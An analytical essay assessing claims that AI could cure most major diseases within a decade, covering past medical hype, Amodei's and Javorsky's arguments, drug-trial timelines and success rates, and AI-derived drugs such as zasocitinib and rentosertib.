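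Human Genome Project scientists promised to read the human genetic sequence within 15 years of starting in 1990, for $3 billion. They finished in 2003, early and under budget, apart from some difficult stretches that took until 2022. The medical promises were less precise. At the White House in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said the work would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, diseases. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, expected a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

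Ten years later, Collins admitted that the effects on everyday medicine had been modest. They have grown since. Doctors now sequence genes to diagnose rare diseases and choose cancer drugs. Genetic studies that built on the project also identified the gene that Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, makes less active. British and American regulators approved Casgevy in late 2023, and its American list price is $2.2 million per patient. Taxpayers and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for much of the sequencing. Investors who bought genomics shares at the height of the excitement in 2000 lost heavily.

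After its Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM trained a version to recommend cancer treatments, working with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. IBM was selling this version as Watson for Oncology, and expected that by the end of 2017 it would cover cancers that make up about 80% of the world's cases. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a separate Watson project, announced in 2013 as part of a mission "aimed at ending cancer", but never put the system into regular clinical use.

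Hospitals in several Asian countries adopted Watson for Oncology. Its recommendations matched doctors' choices in 93% of breast cancer cases at one Indian hospital but in only about half of colon cancer cases at a Korean one, and no trial showed that its advice helped patients live longer. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business in 2022, so its shareholders bore the cost along with hospitals.

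Watson's problems came to light within a few years because hospitals could compare its advice with their own doctors' decisions. A product that gives bad advice loses its customers, but the goal of conquering cancer still raises money even though it was not met by the target date of 1976. Belsunces Gonçalves draws the same contrast between AGI and narrowly defined technologies such as insulin, which recover less easily from failure.

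None of these promises required a particular group of workers to give up their jobs. Many millions of taxpayers shared the cost, and shareholders had chosen to take a risk. Under the trade-off argument, a smaller group would make a much larger sacrifice. In the two cases that eventually helped patients on a large scale, most of the benefits took decades. These are famous cases, picked partly because their promises were so grand, so we can't use them to estimate how often medical promises succeed in general.

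### When critics repeat the sales pitch

Critics can strengthen a promise while attacking it. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology's power but treats the results as bad. The public then hears from both the company and its critics that the product is immensely powerful. Someone who answers the trade-off argument by insisting that AI will wipe out office work within five years has conceded the claim that AI developers most need their customers to believe.

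Rehak (2025) similarly argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that forecasts of mass unemployment make job losses look like a force of nature and hide the managers who decide to cut staff. Rehak adds that the forecasts help companies that sell AI, and employers who can pay frightened workers less. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, applies similar reasoning to warnings of human extinction, which he thinks distract governments from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He has no direct evidence that executives intended this, and allows that they probably just noticed how well the warnings worked. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, neither of whom was selling a chatbot, also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

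A claim may be criti-hype and still be true. Rehak's paper describes large language models as useful for entertainment, artistic inspiration, spam and help with programming, which badly understates what they can do in 2026. A critic who plays down a technology to avoid advertising it can also mislead people. A bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain needs an accurate forecast, whoever profits from it.

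Grand promises also have a good defence. Research often requires people to commit years of work before they know the result, and they are more willing to do so if they expect others to join them. According to *Sociology of Low Expectations*, a study of biomedicine, optimistic visions help build alliances and settle who will be responsible for what. *Blood, meat, and upscaling tissue engineering* calls such stories essential for raising funds but warns they can tie researchers to one path. Sociologists of expectations mostly don't try to judge whether the promises are true. *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app as both an emerging technology* explains that their literature makes no claims about the technology itself.

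A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but sometimes the claim is true. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech stood to earn billions from a Covid-19 vaccine and said they could have one by the end of the year, although vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. They tested it in a trial with more than 43,000 volunteers and found it about 95% effective at preventing the disease. Britain authorised it on 2 December.

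## Could AI end most major diseases within a decade?

AI probably won't end most major diseases within a decade, judging by the evidence available in December 2026. A new drug typically spends about ten years in human testing and review, and researchers still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's, one of the four diseases on Amodei's list. But there is a longer argument for his forecast than the sentence in the investor video suggests, and some of the usual objections to it are weaker than they seem.

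### Amodei's argument

The argument comes from Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a powerful AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His five-to-ten-year estimate starts only once such a system exists. In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer.

Amodei then asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes when whoever does it is smarter, and what still holds it up. Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output from adding a little more of one input. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five possible limits: cells and animals grow at their own speed, data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and nobody can break the laws of physics. In biology he worries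 mostly about speed, data and complexity, and also about legal and bureaucratic delays once clinical trials begin. He expects AI to get around some of these limits in time, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals.

Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei answers that his virtual biologist would run its own experiments to collect the data it needed.

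He also estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from only about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. His examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells from a patient, reprogram them to attack cancer and put them back. He believes powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Five to ten years would then bring as much progress as human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

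Amodei gives several reasons for the tenfold figure. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Successful projects often started small and with little support, so lack of money was apparently not what held discovery back. Since most discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could work on them at the same time. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

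People outside the AI companies have made similar forecasts. Forethought, a research group, argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and the tenfold figure is probably the shakiest of them. He looks at discoveries that succeeded and leaves out the equally gifted people who spent 25 years on an idea that went nowhere. Faster discovery also helps patients only as much as the later stages allow. The economist Benjamin Jones models this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If a treatment takes five years to discover and five years to test, making discovery ten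 times faster cuts the total from ten years to five and a half, which is less than twice as fast, and even instant discovery would leave five years of testing.

Amodei's forecast for cancer goes further than the trend he bases it on. He writes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so most cancer would disappear this century anyway, and that cuts of 95% or more in both cases and deaths seem possible. A 2% annual decline would lower death rates by 87% over a century and take almost 150 years to reach 95%. American rates have actually fallen more slowly since 1991, by roughly 1.3% a year, which would add up to a little over 70% in a century. Some of that decline came from people quitting smoking, which faster laboratory work can't repeat.

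### From proteins to simulated cells

Hassabis has also suggested that a decade might be enough. He would start with the parts of the cell and work upwards. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, according to *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026). Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and the protein's shape shows chemists where a molecule might fit. A scientist writing for Cancer Research UK (2026) analysed the public AlphaFold models with their laboratory and found that the models had doubled the number of proteins drug developers could target.

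Ramesh reports that Hassabis accepts that a protein's structure is only one part of the problem. Researchers must also show that a compound works as intended, has suitable properties and doesn't cause harmful side effects. According to Fortune (2026), Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said in an interview that predicting structures was maybe a thousandth of the problems his industry faces. He wants companies to build many other narrow models like those that predict structures, because biology, unlike language, doesn't follow the same rules everywhere.

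Hassabis's longer-term goal is a virtual cell, a computer model that would react to a drug as a living cell does. He has suggested beginning with yeast, a single-celled organism. Researchers could test thousands of changes on the computer and take only the best to the laboratory. This could save years of work, but yeast has no liver that a drug could damage and no immune system that a tumour could evade, so even a perfect model of a yeast cell would be little help in predicting whether a cancer drug is safe in people. TIME (2026) published a similar hope for cancer, that AI would work out the rules of cancer biology as AlphaFold worked out those of protein folding.

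### Javorsky's argument about data

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, doubts that the comparison with AlphaFold holds. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that medicine is held back more by a lack of data, good incentives and well-designed rules than by a lack of intelligence. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill in 2011, the five-year survival rate was 20%, and 14 years later she found that it had risen to only 21.9%.

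AlphaFold needed both clever engineering and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists founded in 1971. For decades, researchers worked out protein structures by experiment and deposited each one with its sequence in a standard form. By the time Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the archive held about 170,000 structures. Cancer researchers have no comparable archive. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said the United States doesn't even have a national collection that combines the genetic data and scans hospitals already gather.

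The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American project, analysed tumours from about 11,000 patients. *The Patient Puzzle* (2025), by Turbine, a company that sells simulated cells, reports finding around 800 cases in the data that linked a patient's molecular profile before treatment with the treatment that followed. Those patients had many kinds of cancer and received many different drugs, so there may be only a handful of examples of any one combination of cancer and drug.

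Ordinary medical records are more plentiful but less reliable. Javorsky points out that American hospitals designed theirs largely for billing. Thomas (2024), in *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine*, adds that records leave out whatever doctors didn't believe. The neurologist Ilene Ruhoy had trouble persuading her colleagues to order a brain scan, and by the time they did, her tumour was seven centimetres across. Even perfect scan-reading software could not have found it before a scan was ordered.

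Javorsky also argues that biology has no basic rules from which an AI could calculate the answer, as it might in mathematics. By her estimate, computer chips covering the whole Earth would take the age of the universe to simulate one human body for a week. That may be true of a simulation that follows every atom, but a useful model can skip most of the detail. AlphaFold learned patterns from known protein structures instead of simulating the physics of folding, and Amodei notes that it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling. Such a model needs data to learn from, so Javorsky's estimate leads back to the problem of data.

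She thinks much of the existing data comes from the wrong species. She told the Center for Humane Technology that more than 90% of the treatments that cure cancer or save lives in mice do nothing useful for people, and the summary of her essay gives the figure as 97%. Researchers often implant human tumours in young mice with weakened immune systems, whereas most cancer patients are old and have had the disease for years. An AI that learned from such experiments might find treatments that work in mice but not in people.

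Javorsky's historical evidence is less convincing. She writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and by some estimates only 73 days in 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals barely changed. The 73-day figure is a projection that the American physician Peter Densen published in 2011, and it refers to the amount of information, which can grow without a better understanding of disease. Cancer death rates have in fact fallen, and the FDA's drug centre approved about 46 new drugs a year in the decade to 2024, roughly twice as many as in the 2000s.

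Amodei and Javorsky reach different conclusions, but both say that data is scarce, animal experiments mislead and biology takes time. Amodei thinks a sufficiently clever system would run the missing experiments itself. Javorsky replies that science already has more trained people than laboratory benches for them, and that no AI can create more patients or tumour samples. She admires UK Biobank, a project that has followed 500,000 people for some 20 years with detailed scans and blood measurements. An AI could have planned a better study and analysed the results faster, but it would still have had to wait for some of the volunteers to fall ill.

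She also objects to how the money is divided. The National Cancer Institute, the main American funder of basic cancer research, had $7.2 billion in 2025. That is 1.3% of the $540 billion that she says private investors would spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But much of the $540 billion buys data centres that serve all kinds of customers, and investors who withdrew their money would not necessarily give it to cancer researchers.

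Other scientists take a position between hers and Amodei's. The American energy secretary has claimed that AI could make most cancers manageable in five to eight years. Asked about this, Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded precision oncology programme, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

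### What would count as a cure?

Many of the people who answered Amodei's video in November 2026 were enthusiastic about AI. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine, considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) includes Topol's reply that curing all these diseases in ten years is impossible. Lauterbach, who trained as a doctor before entering politics, said the same of cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, as Constantin reported. Ricks said the outcome would be amazing but was unlikely, and expected "steady and incremental" progress.

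Some of the disagreement is about what would count as a cure. Catherine Young of Harvard's school of public health points out that cancer is more than 200 diseases with different causes and biology. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes her as saying that cancer scientists rarely talk about curing it as a whole. Cells within a single tumour can also differ, so a drug may kill most of them but leave a few resistant ones from which the tumour can regrow.

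A doctor might say that a patient is cured when the tumour has gone and doesn't return. Curing a type of cancer would mean doing this for nearly everyone who has it, as doctors now do for most men with testicular cancer. (That example makes Javorsky's remark that nobody has ever cured a complex chronic disease seem too strong.) Curing cancer in general would mean doing the same for all the common types. Lung cancer, the deadliest, kills about 1.8 million of the nearly 10 million people who die of cancer each year, so a drug that cured every case of it would still leave more than four-fifths of cancer deaths.

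Patients can also benefit greatly without a cure. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, told Amodei that a realistic aim was to make advanced cancer a chronic condition that people live with, like HIV. Many patients would be delighted, but they would still need drugs and check-ups for life, and the disease would still exist.

Amodei promised less in his 2024 essay than in his video for two of the four diseases. He expected AI to prevent Alzheimer's but warned that existing damage might be very difficult to reverse. If he was right, millions of people who already have the disease will not be cured by 2036. He listed heart disease under "improved treatment". He predicted cures for most cases of mental illness, though he admitted that he was no expert in psychiatry.

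Huffington raises a different objection. She cites an estimate that 80% of chronic disease and early death comes from how people live, and she doubts that AI can change human nature. She has a business interest here, since her company helped found an AI health-coaching firm with money from OpenAI's start-up fund. She also underrates drugs. The new weight-loss injections work largely by reducing appetite, so medicine can sometimes change behaviour even when years of good advice have failed.

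### A molecule found in January 2027

Suppose an AI system finds a promising molecule for a common cancer in January 2027. The table shows its development at a typical pace and at a very fast one. The typical times are round figures close to the average for drugs companies developed between 2011 and 2020. They also fit a count in an anonymous reply to Amodei, in which the 20 most recently approved drugs had taken a median of ten years from first human test to approval.

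| Stage | Typical time | Finished | Very fast | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | January 2029 | 1 year | January 2028 |
| Phase 1 | 2 years | January 2031 | 6 months | July 2028 |
| Phase 2 | 3½ years | July 2034 | 18 months | January 2030 |
| Phase 3 | 3½ years | January 2038 | 2 years | January 2032 |
| FDA review | 1 year | January 2039 | 6 months | July 2032 |

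At the typical pace, the drug arrives more than two years after Amodei's deadline of November 2036. To meet the deadline, it would have had to enter phase 1 in November 2026, the month he made the promise. According to Ramesh, Anthropic said in October 2026 that most of its own drug research had not yet reached human testing. The fast schedule leaves about four years to spare, but after approval doctors would still have to find and treat patients to eliminate the disease. Even the fast schedule ends after the five years in which Amodei expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

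However, the molecule will probably fail. The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6–7% of drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. Industry figures put more of the failures in phase 1 and fewer in phase 3, but the overall success rate is similar, at about 8%. All the drugs that enter trials looked good in the laboratory, and usually in animals too, so critics who cite both these failures and Javorsky's mice are largely counting the same problem twice.

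AI could improve these odds or this schedule in several ways. The next table compares them, taking 27.5% as the phase 3 success rate.

| Change | Molecules entering trials | Expected successes | Approval date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.4 | January 2039 |
| Twice as many candidates | 200 | 12.7 | January 2039 |
| All three phases take half as long | 100 | 6.4 | July 2034 |
| Better targets double success in phase 2 | 100 | 12.7 | January 2039 |
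| Better targets double success in phases 2 and 3 | 100 | 25.4 | January 2039 |

Only faster trials would bring this molecule to patients before the deadline. But better targets would do most to increase the number of useful drugs, because each trial would be more likely to succeed. Phase 2 is often where researchers first learn whether they were right about the disease, and a drug that blocks a protein with no role in the disease will fail however well it is designed. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the choice of target. An AI that understood disease well enough to choose such targets routinely would be far more useful than one that only produced molecules.

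Producing more drug candidates is the easiest improvement for AI to deliver, and the least useful. Twice as many candidates require twice as many early trials, and Javorsky warns that AI could flood the system with molecules when there aren't enough patients to test them on. Extra candidates also help less when they rely on the same wrong assumption. If 12 drugs each had an independent 6% chance of success, the odds of at least one succeeding would be slightly better than even. If all 12 attack the same wrong target, they will probably all fail. Drug companies spent decades testing one Alzheimer's treatment after another against the protein amyloid, with mostly disappointing results.

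Trial times and failure rates don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, but drug company executives have their own reasons to play it down, since some AI start-ups hope to replace them. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, which sells the sickle cell treatment Casgevy, said his company had tried out about 50 AI firms and that none had independently produced a working drug. He dismissed the idea that AI could cure 90% of human diseases in seven years as "complete BS". Vertex's experience is better evidence about past products than about powerful AI, which Amodei expects to be far more capable.

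### Could the trials go faster?

Amodei anticipated the objection about trials. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but says much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well would need much less testing.

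The statistics support him. Suppose half the patients on the existing treatment die within two years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new drug reduces this to 45%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug reduces deaths to 25%, they need only about 55 in each group. Recruiting 110 patients is much quicker than recruiting more than 3,000.

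Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, went from its first human test in June 1998 to FDA approval in May 2001. It blocks a faulty protein that drives the disease, and it worked so well in early patients that the FDA did not wait for the results of a phase 3 trial. Most patients who take it now live about as long as other people, although many must keep taking it. Imatinib is a strong precedent for Amodei's argument because a better target led to both a better drug and a faster trial, but few cancers depend so heavily on a single fault.

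Amodei cites the Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised after about nine months and, he thinks, could have authorised after two. He concludes that a year from start to finish is realistic for an excellent drug. Javorsky considers Covid a poor guide. People who catch the virus usually show symptoms within days, so a trial in the middle of a pandemic quickly produces enough cases to compare. The vaccine makers were also building on more than ten years of earlier work on mRNA. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, argues that with slower illnesses people can take whole lifetimes to get sick and recover, however intelligent the system studying them.

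Javorsky is as keen as Amodei to reform the rules for testing and approving drugs. She wants trials that test several drugs under one plan and adapt as results come in. She would also let the FDA approve promising drugs conditionally, provided that companies complete a second, stricter trial and quickly withdraw any drug that fails it. Her top technical priority is finding reliable surrogate markers, measurements that change early and predict how patients will do later. If a blood test at six months could show who would be alive in five years, a trial might take one year instead of six.

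A bad marker can make things worse. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's because it cleared amyloid from the brain, even though its two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. Biogen, the manufacturer, discontinued the drug in 2024. Proving that a marker works also takes time, because researchers must follow patients long enough to see whether it predicted their outcomes. AI could help by searching for markers in records from projects such as UK Biobank, which have already followed people for decades.

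The wait is hardest to shorten for prevention, which is what Amodei's essay promised for Alzheimer's. The disease develops over many years before anyone notices symptoms. If a healthy woman who would have become forgetful at 75 starts taking a preventive drug at 60, in 2032, nobody will know until 2047 whether it worked. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might similarly double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without yet knowing it.

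## What has AI brought to patients so far?

By December 2026, AI had helped doctors find more breast cancers and identify a treatment that reduced deaths from Covid-19. But the FDA had not approved any drug whose target or molecule researchers had found with AI. No such approval appears in IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), updated in October, or in AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*, last checked on 18 November.

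A headline about an AI breakthrough in medicine can refer to any of five levels of progress. The first is a laboratory finding from work on molecules, cells or animals. The second is a drug candidate, a molecule that a company has chosen to develop. The third is a result from trials in people, and the fourth is a regulator's approval. The fifth is a measured benefit, evidence that something patients can already get helps them live longer or stay healthier.

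| Level | A leading example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory finding | Proteins designed with OpenAI's general models attach to their targets | November 2026 |
| Drug candidate | Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, has nominated 31 and has clearance to test 13 in people | July 2026 |
| Trial result | Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, beats an approved rival in phase 3 | June 2026 |
| Approval | None yet for an AI-discovered drug; FDA decision due on zasocitinib | March 2027 |
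| Measured benefit | Baricitinib, an arthritis drug that AI suggested for Covid-19, reduces deaths | 2022 |

### A pill for psoriasis

Zasocitinib treats plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy, scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on signals that cause inflammation. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it.

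Takeda ran two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 adults. Patients took zasocitinib, a placebo or an older pill called apremilast, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) gives the results after 16 weeks:

| | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 69–71% | 30–32% | 11–13% |
| Completely clear skin | 25–33% | 3–4% | About 1% |
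| Serious medical problems | 3.0% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

The last row counts every serious problem during those weeks, whether or not the drug caused it. The investigators saw no new safety concern, but regulators will presumably look at the difference.

On 11 June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had also beaten Sotyktu, the only TYK2 drug already on sale for psoriasis. Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026) points out that Sotyktu was the second approved treatment the pill had outperformed. The trial enrolled 606 people in eight countries (Takeda, 2026). After 16 weeks, 35% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, a difference of about one patient in five. The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's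 psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

These are strong results from large trials, but injections can already clear many patients' skin. The main gain is that more people could get a similar result from a pill. Psoriasis can make life miserable, but it isn't one of the four diseases that Amodei said would become relics.

### Did AI discover it?

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-discovered drug. AI didn't find its target, an enzyme called TYK2. Drug companies already knew that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, and Sotyktu, which does this, has been on sale since 2022. The difficulty was chemical, because TYK2 closely resembles other enzymes in its family, and a drug that blocks those too can cause side effects.

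Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes how the software company's scientists began working with Nimbus on the inhibitor in 2016. They relied on large-scale simulations that use the laws of physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. The team also used machine learning, which instead finds patterns in earlier examples, and assessed more than 13,000 compounds.

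Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interview with a Takeda executive, presents the result as AI-driven design. But Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, the company that identified the compound in 2020, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI. His company would benefit from the publicity, which makes his reluctance more believable. Still, he told Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that computational chemistry combined with AI was "fundamental to our approach".

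FDA approval records can't be used to identify AI-discovered drugs because they don't show whether a company used AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Trackers also disagree about which drug is furthest along. AIAIAI.FYI puts zasocitinib closest to approval, while IntuitionLabs calls rentosertib the furthest-advanced case, though it is at least three years behind zasocitinib. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) criticises the AI label for covering very different companies, from those that build models to those that use them alongside ordinary laboratory work.

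### A drug with a stronger claim

Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software ranked a protein called TNIK, which cancer researchers had already studied, as the most promising target of its kind. A second program then designed molecules to block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, and that the drug was safe enough in a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

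The next trial, a small, early phase 2 trial known as phase 2a, gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured the most air each patient could force out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. According to *AI Meets IPF*, a post by the company, this amount rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

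Those groups are very small. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, ran from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186 for the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo. By a rough calculation from these ranges, the drug group gained about 119 millilitres more than the placebo group. The margin of error is slightly larger than that, so the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial's main purpose was to test safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions rare cases of liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

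Another lung fibrosis drug, pamrevlumab, also looked promising in phase 2, where it slowed the loss of lung capacity in a trial of 103 patients, but it did no better than a placebo in phase 3 in 2023. Rentosertib will face competition from two older drugs that slow the disease. Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* quotes one expert who thinks they will be hard to displace as their patents expire and they become cheaper.

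The first patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial took a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 people and give each either the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, and the company hopes for approval in September 2030.

Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the trial "surprisingly traditional". The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the early work, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so development would take almost 11 years in total. The company says the early work usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI saved between one and two and a half years. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, that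 drug will also have taken about 11 years from the start of the partnership with Schrödinger.

### Failures and success rates

Several other AI drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug never got past an early trial. It failed even though Verge had chosen the drug's target by analysing tissue from patients, which avoids Javorsky's objection to mice.

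*AI in Drug Discovery* describes further setbacks at three of the best-known companies. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited effectiveness, Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after seeing a competitor's data, and BenevolentAI cut staff when its lead drug failed. DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials, appeared safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions can depend on business strategy and competition as well as the molecule.

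Most drugs fail however researchers find them, so the failures of AI-derived drugs can only be judged against the usual failure rate. In the best-known comparison, the Boston Consulting Group found that 21 of the 24 AI-derived molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 had succeeded. *Redefining drug discovery* reports this 88% success rate alongside a historical rate of 40–65%. In phase 2, about 40% of the AI molecules succeeded, which is normal for the industry, though even fewer had got that far.

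*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body absorbs and removes as intended, which helps in phase 1. Success in phase 2 depends more on choosing the right target, and AI has shown no such advantage there.

Even the phase 1 advantage may not be due to AI. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, critics say that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Luck is a weaker explanation, because if the true success rate were 70%, the FDA's figure for all drugs, 24 molecules would do this well only about 4% of the time. But the companies did not choose their projects at random, and this calculation can't correct for that.

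If the advantage is real, its value depends on the historical success rate used for comparison. At the FDA's rates for all three phases, raising phase 1 success from 70% to 88% would increase the number of successful drugs from about six to about eight per 100 that enter trials. ProMarket puts the historical phase 1 rate at about half, which would mean a three-quarters increase in successful drugs. Neither improvement, though welcome, would end most diseases.

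Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines, has no trial results yet. In January 2025 he hoped to have its first AI-designed drugs in human trials by the end of that year. A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. Even if the company meets that date, it will only be starting phase 1 trials, so patients are unlikely to get one of its drugs before the 2030s.

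### Proteins and enzymes from general models

Drug companies mostly used specialised tools to find the drugs above. In autumn 2026, the developers of general AI systems announced their own laboratory findings.

OpenAI reported on 24 November, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The company tested designs against five targets and found signs of binding to all of them. Specialised models still helped produce the sequences and pick the candidates. UA.News, summarising an article in *Nature*, reported that about 11% of the designs bound.

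An 11% success rate is useful. If each design has that chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But to treat patients, the protein must also change the course of a disease, reach the right part of the body and avoid provoking the immune system. OpenAI has not shown any of this in patients.

When Amodei renewed his forecast in September, he cited Anthropic's discovery. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic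 told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

The dispute matters a great deal for judging whether Claude can make discoveries on its own, but much less for patients, who would benefit equally from an enzyme found by either team. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Casgevy, a CRISPR therapy, was approved about 11 years after scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA.

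### Benefits already in use

One of AI's clearest benefits to patients so far is the use of baricitinib, an arthritis pill, to treat Covid-19. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing medicines that might help against the new coronavirus, and proposed baricitinib. A British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients later found that 12% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who were not. Before rounding, the difference is roughly one death prevented for every 80 people treated. The FDA fully approved this use in May 2022. Doctors were trying many drugs that calm the immune system and might have tried baricitinib anyway, so it's hard to say how many of those lives AI saved.

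AI also helps with diagnosis. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software sorted breast scans by risk, so most needed only one radiologist instead of the usual two. Doctors found 29% more cancers and read 44% fewer scans. Finding a cancer earlier doesn't always save a life, and the trial has not shown a reduction in deaths. The trial is also one of the few cases in which the same software improved care and reduced staff workload.

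The evidence for general models is newer and weaker. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, studied nearly 40,000 visits in 2025. Clinicians who had an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. Many common illnesses clear up without the right treatment, which may partly explain this. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome.

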